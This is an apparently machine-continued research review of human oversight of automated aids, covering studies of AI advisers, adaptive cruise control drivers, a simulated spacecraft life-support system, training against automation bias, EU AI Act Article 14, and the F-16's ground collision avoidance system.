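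The informed people improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task on a 100-point scale. The uninformed people improved by about 0.6 points per task, which was not significant. Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign that understanding the advisers helps over time. But each estimate has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. When the advisers' maps agreed, telling people about the advisers made no clear difference to the quality of their decisions.

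Informed people also agreed with the advisers more often. To measure whether this agreement was appropriate, the researchers counted how often people accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones, and found no difference between the groups. They conclude that understanding the advisers increased acceptance without causing over-reliance.

A hypothetical example shows why this conclusion is doubtful. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and someone accepts 60% of its correct suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones. This person agrees with the adviser 50% of the time and responds appropriately 60% of the time. If the person starts accepting 80% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, agreement rises to 70% but appropriate responses stay at 60%. The person has become more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. Narayanan and Feigh's results are consistent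 with this pattern.

The experiment also did not test whether people had understood the explanation, so it is unclear how accurate their mental models were. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) did test understanding. In that study, 48 people watched a video about an AI writing assistant before using it to write a cover letter. Half saw a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half saw a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

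People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors. In an exploratory analysis, they also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. The participants may instead have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to spelling and grammar.

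These results also call for caution. In the eight-person pilot, people who saw the longer video accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions. In the main study, 42% of people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted, but they do not report checking whether it explained errors in the finished letters. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, though this matters less because the researchers planted the mistakes.

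The longer video explained how the assistant produced text, which did little to help anyone spot a misspelled word. People overseeing a machine need to know where it goes wrong and what to check. An explanation of how it works may leave this out and still make them more confident.

### What to put in a briefing

Participants in the aircraft study mostly wanted to know how the aircraft made decisions and what it did better or worse than they did. Twenty-three said it was valuable to understand its decisions, especially how it planned its path and chose targets, because they could then anticipate its actions and give useful commands. A briefing for this aircraft could give them that information without formulas.

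| Topic | What the briefing could tell the operator |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | It goes to the nearest target that fits its priorities, even if there is a cluster further away. |
| Automatic mode | It concentrates on one quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more unidentified targets than any other. |
| Strength | It withstands damage better than your aircraft, so consider giving it the weapons. |
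| Weakness | It cannot identify every weapon in time by itself. To finish early, you will have to take some risk too. |
| Learning | It follows the same rules in every round and does not learn from your commands. |

The line about weakness matters because a briefing that mentions only the aircraft's toughness could lead people to adopt the readers' safe strategy without knowing what they are giving up. The line about learning would correct a common misconception among novices. People with AI experience wanted more technical detail, which the trainer could put in an appendix.

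Operators also need time to try the machine out. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that some people tested an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious, then used its response to decide how to work with it later. A practice round could encourage this. A trainer could place the aircraft between one nearby target and a distant cluster of targets, ask the trainee which the aircraft will choose, then let it fly. The trainee could also let the aircraft take damage in automatic mode and watch how its priorities change.

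Practice probably works better with some guidance at the start. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people who had early guidance on how to use an AI partner's help on a logistics task worked with it much better than people who learned at their own pace, and they tended to score higher. Two earlier pilot studies in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit for teamwork but no improvement in performance.

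The guided part should resemble the real task. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026), a set of guidelines for researchers, describes a scripted introduction built around a generic voice example. The introduction did not prepare people to use the feature they needed, and they fell back on familiar commands. The guidelines recommend exercises that resemble the main task, followed by a trial period without pressure to perform.

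*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) recommends that briefings in medical training state an AI system's role, scope and known limits, and that the discussion after an exercise bring out mistaken expectations. This is advice rather than an experimental result, but it addresses a weakness in both the aircraft and disaster-relief studies, where nobody checked before the main task whether people had understood what they were told about the AI. Trainers also have to decide whether to include machine failures in practice, and researchers have tested this with a simulated life-support system.

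A briefing can also become outdated. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *There's no "I" in HAT* that people may not know what an update to an AI teammate changed, or why. If an update lowered the aircraft's threshold from seven extra targets to five, an operator who had learned the old rule would make confident but wrong predictions. Studies of drivers suggest that operators may also forget limits they seldom encounter.

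Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with structured practice and free experimentation, but did not test the combination. A fourth group that read the description and then practised with the aircraft would have shown whether practice makes readers more willing to experiment. Giving the quiz before the first round as well as after the last would have shown how much people learned from the preparation and how much they learned during the mission.

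## What drivers remember about the limits of adaptive cruise control

An operator may read an accurate description of a machine's limits and forget part of it before needing it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from drivers who use adaptive cruise control (ACC). ACC holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car when necessary to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. It can miss motorcycles, stationary vehicles and cars cutting in from the next lane, and it may not brake hard enough if the car in front stops suddenly.

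### One system, three descriptions

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how the first description of ACC affects what drivers later believe about it. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17. One group read an accurate description, one read an over-favourable description that left out real problems, and one read an over-critical description that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times over six weeks, with identical ACC.

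Matthias Beggiato describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Drivers filled in questionnaires about what they thought the system could do and how much they trusted and accepted it.

| Description | Mental model after driving | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Served as the standard for the other groups | Rose steadily |
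| Over-favourable | Moved towards the accurate group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Over-critical | Moved towards the accurate group's, as the invented problems faded | Started lower, then rose |

Trust rose in the accurate group and fell in the over-favourable group, although both used the same system on the same road. The groups differed in whether drivers knew about the problems beforehand, so the failures alone can't explain the changes in trust. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) summarises the experiment, in which drivers given the over-favourable description learned from the failures but ended up trusting the system least. People can therefore reach similar mental models of a machine and still trust it to different degrees. Perhaps drivers who discover one omission suspect others.

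Less trust does not necessarily make a driver less safe. The experiment also ended after three drives, so it doesn't show whether trust would have recovered over months of ordinary use.

Beggiato also measured attention by giving people a visual side task while they drove, reasoning that they would do less of it when they expected trouble. Accurately informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the over-favourable description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. In this case, knowing about a limit changed what drivers did as well as what they said.

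### Limits that drivers never meet

In the simulator, the over-critical group forgot problems that did not exist, so their mental models became more accurate. Forgetting is dangerous when a problem is real but rare, because drivers who have not yet encountered it cannot tell from experience whether it exists.

The follow-up study suggests that drivers do forget real limits. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people with no experience of ACC read the owner's manual, then drive a car with the system ten times over two months. Limits described in the manual tended to disappear from drivers' mental models if the drivers did not encounter them on the road.

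Meanwhile, the drivers' trust, acceptance and learning grew following a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. All three levelled off fairly high after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving. A driver could therefore feel fully used to the system after one long day at the wheel, without having experienced its rarer failures.

A hypothetical example shows why forgetting is a mistake here. Suppose a limit affects one drive in 50. The chance of not meeting it in ten drives is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so most drivers would see nothing wrong. If a driver was 90% sure at the start that the manual was right about this limit, and would certainly never meet it if the manual was wrong, Bayes' rule gives

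P(limit is real, given ten uneventful drives) = (0.90 × 0.82) / (0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.88

Ten uneventful drives should barely change a driver's expectation of a problem described in the manual. A driver who no longer expects it has given those drives far too much weight or has forgotten reading about it. Beggiato recommends that cars occasionally remind drivers of the system's limits, for instance on the dashboard display.

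The follow-up was small and had no comparison group. The drivers also took the same route every time, so they faced fewer kinds of situations than most car owners do. On varied roads they might have encountered more of the system's limits and remembered them better.

### What a name suggests

Many people have beliefs about what a car can do before they read any description of it. In a survey published in 2018 by the American motoring organisation AAA, also called *What's in a Name?*, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. These partial automation systems combine adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane, and the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

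The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the names. Its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The others included Super Cruise, the only one of the five that did not require hands on the wheel. People therefore expected too much of Autopilot and too little of Super Cruise. Some may also have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about Teslas, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

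Singer and Jenness controlled what drivers were told about a system before they used it. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used partial automation and taught them to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac, without revealing the system's real name. Half the drivers were told it was called "DriveAssist", and their training stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive", and their training stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same basic safety information and nothing false. Drivers learned from a booklet, a video or a live demonstration, then drove about 31 miles on a motorway.

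After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they always had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight scenarios the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, although the system was not designed to avoid collisions. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

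| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, over all the parts analysed | 77% | 88% |

Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the last two rows show confidence rather than misuse. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the message. The AutonoDrive booklet, for instance, had a photo of a smiling driver with their hands behind their head.

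After the drive, the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight collision scenarios. They were closer because the DriveAssist group had become more confident in five scenarios, while the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve when the set speed was too high also rose, from 27% to 62%.

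Experience had the opposite effect in Beggiato's simulator, where it made mental models more accurate. This is probably because the simulator included the failures, whereas Singer and Jenness chose a quiet road with light traffic. People could not learn from an uneventful drive how the car would handle deer or tight curves, but they seem to have treated it as evidence that the car would cope with them. One easy trip had strengthened their general belief that the system was good.

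Months of use do not reliably correct such beliefs either. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

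The name "Super Cruise" hardly suggests a car that drives itself, so it can't be the main reason for the high figure among its users. Their system let them take their hands off the wheel, and IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes adverts in which Super Cruise drivers clapped along to a song. The owners also differed. For example, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Because people chose their own cars, the survey can't show how much of the gap came from the systems and how much from their owners.

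A driver can also be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it can drive itself. Many of the owners said they had sometimes had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected. Some may have known the limits quite well and judged the risk acceptable.

### Does training change what drivers do?

Experiments show that drivers can learn the limits quickly. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 36 people who had never used ACC or lane-keeping assistance. Twelve read owners' manuals, 12 read an illustrated summary on a tablet, and 12 practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. Everyone took a quiz before training, right after it, and again within about a week, following a drive of roughly 37 minutes on real roads. The table gives the researchers'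 statistical estimates of how much multiple-choice scores rose from the first quiz.

| Training | Straight after training | Within about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' manuals | +49 points | +46 points |
| Illustrated summary | +67 points | +60 points |
| Simulator | +40 points | +42 points |

Scores did not fall significantly between the two later quizzes, and by the last one the groups did not clearly differ. This does not contradict Beggiato's finding that knowledge fades, because a week is a short time in which to forget and people had already answered similar questions twice.

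On the road, the group that had read the summary switched on ACC 1.45 times as often as the group that had read the manuals, and lane-keeping 1.40 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but the count doesn't measure how well drivers were watching the road. Drivers may switch a system on often because they turn it off at the right moments, because they like it, or because they are still getting used to the buttons.

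Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, tested behaviour more directly. They ran two experiments with 60 drivers each, varying the content of the training, whether it took place on video or in a car, and whether people practised or only watched. Every version improved drivers' knowledge, and training with feedback improved it most. The drivers then faced simulated situations that the automation could not handle reliably. The researchers found no evidence that any type of training significantly improved drivers' decisions about when to switch the system off.

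This is the clearest case of better knowledge without better behaviour, but the experiments only compare kinds of training with each other. Everyone received some training and drove only afterwards, so the results don't show how untrained drivers would have done. With groups of 15 to 20 people, the experiments could also have missed a moderate difference.

Findings from other studies differ on whether knowledge changes behaviour. A 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues, cited in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's review of earlier experiments, found that information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes another 2019 study, by Manser and colleagues, in which training improved how drivers scanned the road while the automation was on. In *Reaction to a critical situation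 during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), 26 people faced a situation where ACC failed. Users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted, but their trust in it had no effect.

One possible explanation is that drivers who know a limit of ACC may still fail to see when it applies. To act on "ACC may not detect stationary vehicles", a driver has to notice a queue ahead, realise that the car has not reacted to it and brake in time. IIHS tested part of this by showing 80 people videos of a Mercedes dashboard. Half of them first received a short lesson on its symbols. The lesson helped people notice when the steering assistance was inactive, but with or without it, most people struggled to understand what was happening when ACC had not detected a vehicle ahead because the vehicle was still out of range.

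Live demonstrations can also have a drawback. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, drivers who had seen one rated their training the most useful but were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the system unexpectedly handed back control (p = 0.04). They had seen the system work, which may have taught them to relax.

### What applies to professional operators

Most drivers get little training in these systems, and it isn't required. Greatbatch and colleagues cite focus groups in which over three-quarters of drivers had received some instruction at a dealership, but fewer than 17% called it formal. People also borrow cars, and about two in five vehicles in fatal crashes had someone other than the registered owner at the wheel.

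*Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (AAA, 2022) describes a study that tested new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control six times over six months. The owners' understanding improved with use, but did not reach the level of drivers who had received brief formal instruction. A military unit or an airline can require that instruction, test people on it and bar anyone who fails from operating the machine. Surveys of car owners are therefore weak evidence of how much a trained crew knows on its first day.

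Much of the research on drivers is about persuading them to take any training at all, which is less of a problem for an employer. Greatbatch and colleagues lent people a car for a 107-mile drive and offered half of them short interactive lessons along the way. More than 80% of those offered lessons completed most or all of them, but the researchers did not test whether the drivers learned anything.

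Professionals probably forget limits they don't encounter, too. Beggiato's 15 road drivers forgot some of what they knew even though they had read the manual and started with accurate information. Professional operators may go even longer without meeting a rare failure if their machine is very reliable. But their employers can schedule refresher training, and flight training already includes emergencies. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training*, proposed giving drivers similar practice in a simulator and testing them again after about a month, which would test memory better than a quiz within a week.

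A researcher sat beside the drivers in both the Singer and Jenness experiment and the 2025 road test. In that respect, the participants were more like supervised operators than people driving alone, and ordinary drivers may be less careful than these experiments suggest.

Professional operators hear about their equipment's successes, even if they may not see television adverts for it. Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War probably influenced crews much as the AutonoDrive training influenced drivers. Trainers should describe a system's limits before operators first use it, then quiz them some months later on the limits they have not met since. A general question about whether they need to stay alert would reveal very little, since almost all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study answered it correctly.

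## Training operators with failures in a simulated life-support system

Trainers can let operators see the machine fail during practice instead of relying on them to remember a list of limits. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. The system controls oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions by itself until a part breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and suggests what to do. The aid is right most of the time, and the group studied what people did when it was wrong.

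### Two errors over one fault

If a valve becomes blocked and the oxygen level starts to fall, the aid normally raises an alarm, identifies the valve and lists the steps to take. The operator keeps the oxygen steady by hand and orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds. Before ordering it, the operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading disappears after ten seconds.

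An operator makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, such as when the aid raises no alarm and the operator doesn't notice the falling oxygen. An operator makes a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice, such as when the aid raises the alarm but wrongly reports a faulty sensor as the cause, and the operator orders a repair to the sensor. In both cases the operator could have found the aid's mistake by looking at the readings.

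These errors can come from complacency, which is checking the machine less than its failure rate calls for, or from automation bias, which is relying on its output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Hawley suspected automation bias in the Patriot crews. An operator who never opens the oxygen graph shows both, but one who opens every graph and still accepts a false diagnosis is not complacent and may still be biased.

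At a given failure rate, how much an operator should check depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and acting on a false diagnosis wastes 60 seconds. Checking then saves time on average only if more than one diagnosis in three is false (60*p* > 20, where *p* is the share of diagnoses that are false). If a false diagnosis wastes an hour instead, checking saves time when more than one in 180 is false. Calling an operator complacent therefore involves judging the stakes as well as the machine. Manzey's group avoided this problem by telling everyone to cross-check the aid.

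### What two missed faults taught

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. On the first day, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they practised on ten faults with a diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail.

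For the "warning group", the aid then detected and diagnosed all ten practice faults correctly. For the "failure group", it gave no alarm for two of the ten and diagnosed the other eight correctly. The students had to write down every fault, and the experimenter told them after each practice period how well they had done, so nobody in the failure group could overlook the two misses.

In the test that followed, each participant handled 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last and dealt correctly with the rest.

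| | Warning group | Failure group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The failure group watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, and far fewer overlooked the first fault the aid missed. The percentages for that fault match 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, so the comparison seems to leave out two of the 23. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small sample (p < 0.01).

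By the second missed fault, the warning group had almost caught up, apparently because they had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. But they learned it by overlooking a fault until the cabin reached a dangerous state, which would put the crew of a real spacecraft at risk.

The two groups followed the false diagnosis at the end at about the same rate, around 74% overall. Both groups had checked an average of about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's earlier diagnoses, so practice with missed faults had not made students check diagnoses more carefully. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened all the evidence against it.

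The lack of a group difference here is weaker evidence than the difference in missed faults. About 17 of the 23 students followed the false diagnosis. With these numbers, a standard test would find a significant difference only if everyone in one group had followed it and at most about half of the other group had. The test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the training.

### Learning about one function

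Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had run the reverse experiment in 2006. Their aid gave some students false diagnoses during practice but never missed a fault. According to Bahner and colleagues, these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. In an exploratory analysis, the students who had seen false diagnoses did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

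Taken together, the experiments suggest that the students learned about the function that had failed, rather than about the aid as a whole. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See consider part of well-judged trust, and it was a reasonable response to what the students had seen. One way to estimate a failure rate from a few cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record:

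estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

The table applies this rule to the 2008 practice session.

| | Chance that the aid misses a fault | Chance that a diagnosis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Warning group (ten faults, no failures) | 1/12, or 8% | 1/12, or 8% |
| Failure group (two missed faults, eight correct diagnoses) | 3/12, or 25% | 1/10, or 10% |

By this estimate, the failure group had good reason to worry more about missed faults but almost no new reason to worry about diagnoses, and they behaved accordingly.

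The calculation treats the two functions as unrelated, which may be wrong. If the aid missed faults because of a bad sensor, the same sensor could also produce false diagnoses, and someone who knew this should start checking both. The students could not tell from the failures alone whether the functions shared a cause. In other work, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust did spread between the functions of a system. Distrust can also spread from one machine to another.

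The results also don't show what kind of learning took place, because Bahner and colleagues recorded mouse clicks and never asked the students what they believed about the aid. The failure group may have formed a more accurate model of it, or may only have picked up the habit of looking at the gauges when nothing seemed to be happening. The difference would matter if the aid changed, because a student with an accurate model could work out which checks the new version needed, while one with only the habit would keep checking as before.

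Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function operators depend on, and this holds in either case. A crew who have practised only with missed alarms may be no better prepared for a false alarm.

### How long one failure matters

A larger experiment tested whether a long run of good advice makes people careless. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. Half the students received five correct diagnoses in a row and half received 20, and every session then ended with a false diagnosis. Within each half, one group also received a false diagnosis at the start of the session.

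| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure was linked to a much lower error rate. One more error among the students who had met a failure would have left the difference just short of statistical significance, so its size is very uncertain. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected more errors after a longer run of them. But their longest session lasted about two hours, and they point out that such effects may take months or years to develop in real work.

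In the longer sessions, the early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had experienced the failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others, and the difference lasted for the whole session. A trainer who measured only trust might have concluded that the training was no longer having an effect.

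This extra checking didn't measurably slow the students down, so the training seems to have had little downside. But the students couldn't switch the aid off, which some operators might do after an early failure in a real job.

Careful checking over two hours also doesn't show that the effect would last. Over two months, the drivers in Beggiato's study forgot limits described in the manual if they never encountered them on the road. Seeing a failure may be more memorable than reading about one, but none of the cabin experiments tested people weeks later.

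### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found that both affect experts as well as beginners.

Whether the evidence supports this depends on what "prevented" means. The most direct test is in *Automation* (Skitka, 1998), a report to NASA. In a simulated flying task, 144 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. An automated monitor signaled when they should act, but it did not report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students worked alone and others in pairs.

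Skitka compared three kinds of training:

- Some students learned that they could verify the monitor's instructions against the gauges and map.
- Some learned that they must verify them.
- Some also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they could verify followed 3.84, and those told that they must verify followed 3.31. Learning about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but it had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published this result in an article on two-person crews. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference to either type of error, and neither did having a second crew member.

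Even the best-trained students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey if they mean that training cannot eliminate automation bias. But the results contradict them if they mean that training has no effect. The 2012 experiment also contradicts that second claim, since Manzey and colleagues concluded from it that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

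Skitka's training may have reduced only commission errors because operators who have learned to be suspicious of instructions can check the gauge whenever an instruction appears. When the monitor misses an event, no instruction appears, so operators have to remember to check. Bahner's failure group had practised checking without a prompt, which could explain why they got better at catching missed faults. The two experiments used different tasks, and nobody has compared the two kinds of training directly.

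Experience on the job does not seem to be enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation failed. The more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel accountable, but this did not significantly improve their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of this double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

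In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Pilots with a decision aid made more correct decisions than pilots without one when the aid was right, but did worse when it was wrong, even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted the aid. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was.

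Doctors can have the same problem. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

These studies show that skilled people are vulnerable, but they did not compare professionals who had practised with failures to colleagues who hadn't. They are therefore better evidence against relying on experience than against training of the kind Manzey's group used. The same applies to the recent studies of AI advice by Narayanan and Feigh and by Rismani and colleagues. Explanations did not make people in those studies better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but the participants had not first practised catching them.

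### Why a bias can outlast a correct model

People can know that a machine makes mistakes and still follow its wrong instructions. Skitka showed this in a separate experiment with 80 students, half of whom used an automated monitor. The monitor was right 94% of the time, but the students who used it thought it was right only about 82%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always correct.

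In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose cabin faults and passed a test on how to do it. Fourteen then worked without an aid. The other 42 each used one of three aids, after being warned that it was not perfect. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one. Eighteen of the 42 followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The students with an aid had received the same training, so they almost certainly had the skill to diagnose it too.

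One possible reason is that they were attending to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. The students in the cabin had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Skitka's students had to keep tracking their target, and those with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag. Students without the monitor, who had to watch everything themselves, missed an average of 0.18. A busy operator may know that the aid can miss a fault and still not be looking when it does.

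Checking a diagnosis also takes effort. In the 2012 experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis was easy to confirm. To confirm the hardest faults, they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded, and they completed 91.1% of the steps. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself skipped the most steps on these faults, usually the adjustments.

Skipping some checks was sensible. As the session went on, students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened nearly all the essential ones. In Bahner's test, only one of the 12 diagnoses students received was false. If a check took 20 seconds and a mistake wasted 60, a student who cared only about time would have been right to skip the check.

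The strangest errors came from students who had opened every reading they needed. The table shows how often this happened.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Had checked only part of the evidence | Had opened all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | About 17 of 23 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 18 of 42 with an aid | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

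The rows are not strictly comparable, because Bahner's measure counted all relevant readings, while the later experiments counted only the essential ones. But incomplete checking explains only some of the errors in both later experiments.

Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted it, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. The second group may not have noticed anything odd.

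In the second experiment of *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the researchers stopped each session as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Five students had opened all the evidence and still followed the aid, and four of them could not report that evidence correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

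The researchers call the first pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". The four students may have noticed the readings, then remembered them differently once they had made up their minds. But the questions came immediately after the decision, and only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had similar trouble remembering. Professional pilots can have the same problem. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, some pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's current mode and still acted as if it were in a different one.

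The remedy depends on the reason. An employer can give operators fewer competing tasks if their attention is elsewhere, and a designer can put the essential readings on one screen if checking takes too much effort. Telling operators to check more won't help those who already open every reading but don't absorb what it shows. They might do better if they had to write down each reading or make their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, but the cabin experiments did not test either idea.

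### Awareness as a legal requirement

Kahn and colleagues, who compared Patriot with AEGIS, warn that automation bias can erode people's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this risk by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

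These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

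A company might try to meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a warning in the manual. In Bahner's study, eight out of ten people who heard a warning on the day of the test still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. However, that warning was about the aid rather than the overseer's own tendencies, which Article 14 addresses. Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors is closer to what the Act describes, but it reduced only commission errors.

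A radiologist who learned about automation bias in this way might therefore question more of an AI system's false alerts but be no better at noticing a tumour the system failed to mark. Trainers could prepare radiologists for such misses by removing some of the system's marks from practice images, much as Manzey's group removed some of the alarms.

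## Fighter pilots, automatic ground collision avoidance and unreliable drones

Training people by exposing them to a machine's failures is harder when the machine rarely acts. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Most pilots will never need it, so their beliefs about it have to come from tests, training and other pilots' stories.

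### How the system works

Auto-GCAS is meant to keep a working aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. (Hard turns can make fighter pilots black out.) According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software locates the F-16 by satellite and inertial navigation and builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and starts the recovery if that path is about to meet the terrain.

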